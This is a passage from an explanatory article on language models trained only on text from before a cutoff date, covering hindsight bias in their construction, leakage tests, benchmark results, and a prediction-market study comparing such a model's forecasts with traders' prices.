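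He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 filter existing example conversations. It rejected any that mentioned something introduced after 1999, or a subject that existed earlier but became important only later. The second rule itself relies on hindsight. A technology that was obscure in 1998 and succeeded in 2005 would be removed from the examples, while one that stayed obscure could remain. This would push the model away from technologies that later succeeded. The effect is probably small, because the filter applied only to the conversations and not to the much larger body of text the model was trained on first.

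People who know the outcome also decide where a model's training text ends. Luo and colleagues chose 1913 because the First World War began the next year, which is a sensible choice for a historian. But if researchers train models on text that ends just before famous disasters and then ask about disasters, a model that always predicts the worst will seem to forecast well. A fair test would also need cutoffs before uneventful years.

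### Telling ignorance from inability

To test ChronoGPT for leakage, He and colleagues gave each version a list of three consecutive presidents with the years they took office and asked for the next. No version gave the right answer for an election after its cutoff. This could also mean that the versions are bad at naming presidents, but for earlier elections the versions were right 67 times out of 83.

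The models' mistakes weaken the test. All ten versions with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush where the correct answer was Barack Obama, although their text covered most or all of Obama's presidency. If a model can miss a fact that appears in thousands of documents, its failure to produce a leaked fact is weak evidence that nothing leaked. A companion test is more convincing, although it covers only six famous events and so can reveal only a large leak. The versions correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events within their training period, such as the 2003 SARS outbreak, and none of 76 about later events.

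The skill gap shows in general tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where guessing scores about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and talkie 49.8%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, scored 48.8%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%.

Part of that gap comes from the test's language. Luo and colleagues removed questions that depended on modern life and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 others in 19th-century prose. TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0%, while Qwen's fell to 54.0%, slightly above talkie's 52.3%. A model trained only on older text may therefore reason better about its own period than modern tests suggest.

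Transcription errors also weaken these models. Optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text, makes many errors on old print. The Decoder reports that, with the same computing power, models trained on its standard output reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to 70%.

Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation but with text from the web. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. If the twin also forecast the 1930s better than talkie, its advantage could come from better training text as well as from hindsight. Separating the two explanations would require questions whose outcomes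 neither model had read.

Dated models should improve with more text and more parameters. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained dated models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The models approached Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with no date limit, in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. Investment portfolios built with them also performed similarly to those built with models that had read later text. This limits how much hindsight could be inflating the results, at least for this task. But models of this size are still far weaker than the ones people use for forecasting in 2026, and there is far less text from before 1914 than from recent decades.

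Dated models are weak, which is a good reason not to use them for every task. Li and Kakhbod (2025), who built a small dated model called NoLBERT, recommend large modern models for summarising or classifying a document, where the answer is in the text and later knowledge can do little harm. They recommend a dated model for predicting something the document does not state, such as how share prices will react to an earnings call.

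### Can a modern model imitate an old one?

Researchers could avoid the expense of training a new model if a current one could convincingly answer as someone from 1913 would. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested two ways of achieving this. Asking leading models to write as if they lived in the period did not produce convincing text. Training an existing model further on period documents, called fine-tuning, worked better, but human readers could still tell its output from real writing from the period.

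A fine-tuned model may be enough if the aim is only to avoid jarring modern phrases, but it is not enough for a forecast. Further training on books from 1913 changes how the model writes and does not remove the information in its weights about the war that followed. A reader may find that hindsight harder to notice when the model imitates the period well.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gave more mixed results. It tested models on questions drawn from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the correct answer compared with wrong ones, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write answers themselves. None of the models represented the period in a fully persuasive way.

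The first kind of score is more relevant to estimating a contemporary probability, because that task requires the model to weigh possible outcomes by the evidence available at the time, not to write elegantly about them. However, the benchmark measures how well an answer fits its period, not whether knowledge of later events influenced it. A commercial model could write a faultless editorial in the style of June 1914 and still give war too high a probability.

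### Against the odds of the day

The best check on a model trained only on text from before the event would be to compare its probabilities with those that people gave at the time. *NoLBERT Calls It* (Vatsal, 2026) comes closest. It uses Kalshi, a prediction market where traders can buy a contract that pays a dollar if a company's executives say a particular word on their next earnings call.

NoLBERT is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for another program to use. Li and Kakhbod trained it only on text from 1976 to 1995, and Vatsal trained it further on earnings calls up to 2023. The resulting system estimates the probability that executives will use a given word on a company's next call, based on the company's two previous calls and a record of how often executives have used the word. Vatsal tested it on 70,231 contracts for calls in 2025 and 2026, so the encoder's training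 text could not have included the outcomes.

The encoder improved the Brier score by 2.7% compared with the word's history alone. Encoders trained on modern text did no better, so using old training text did not visibly hurt accuracy on this narrow task. Adding the system's forecast to the market price a week before the call improved the Brier score by 2.3% compared with the price alone. A rule that traded on the difference between the two earned 5.4 cents per contract after fees on later calls, compared with 0.3 cents for the same rule based on the price alone.

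Over the following week, the price moved about a third of the way towards the system's forecast. The outcomes justified a move of about that size, so if the price was 40% and the forecast was 70%, the best estimate was about 50%. The forecast added information that traders had missed, but when the two disagreed, the price was usually more accurate. A dated model can be free of hindsight and still be a poor guide to the probability at the time when used alone.

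Vatsal also measured how much a backtest overstates an encoder's performance on years covered by its training text. The overstatement was 5.5 times as large for a model based on FinBERT, a conventional finance model, as for the NoLBERT version. The ratio does not give the size of either effect, so both could be small. The NoLBERT version was also trained on the calls up to 2023, so it is not fully restricted to earlier text. Still, the comparison suggests that the text used in the first stage of training affects backtest results even when a later stage covers the same years.

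This is a favourable case for a small model because the questions are simple, there are tens of thousands of them, and the evidence fits into two documents. It also concerns new events, where any model would have been free of hindsight. Levine et al. and Luo et al. measured surprise and recall, but neither team reports comparing its model's probabilities with the odds people gave at the time.

In principle, a model's estimate of the risk of war in the summer of 1914 could be compared with what investors thought at the time. Government bond prices and insurance rates from those months roughly reflect their views. A researcher could ask TypewriterLM for an estimate, but most of its training text comes from the 19th century, and almost none of it is news. Its forecast would rest on older information than newspaper readers had in July 1914. The researcher would have to supply that month's newspapers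 in the prompt, one day at a time, and choose them without favouring reports that now look like warnings.
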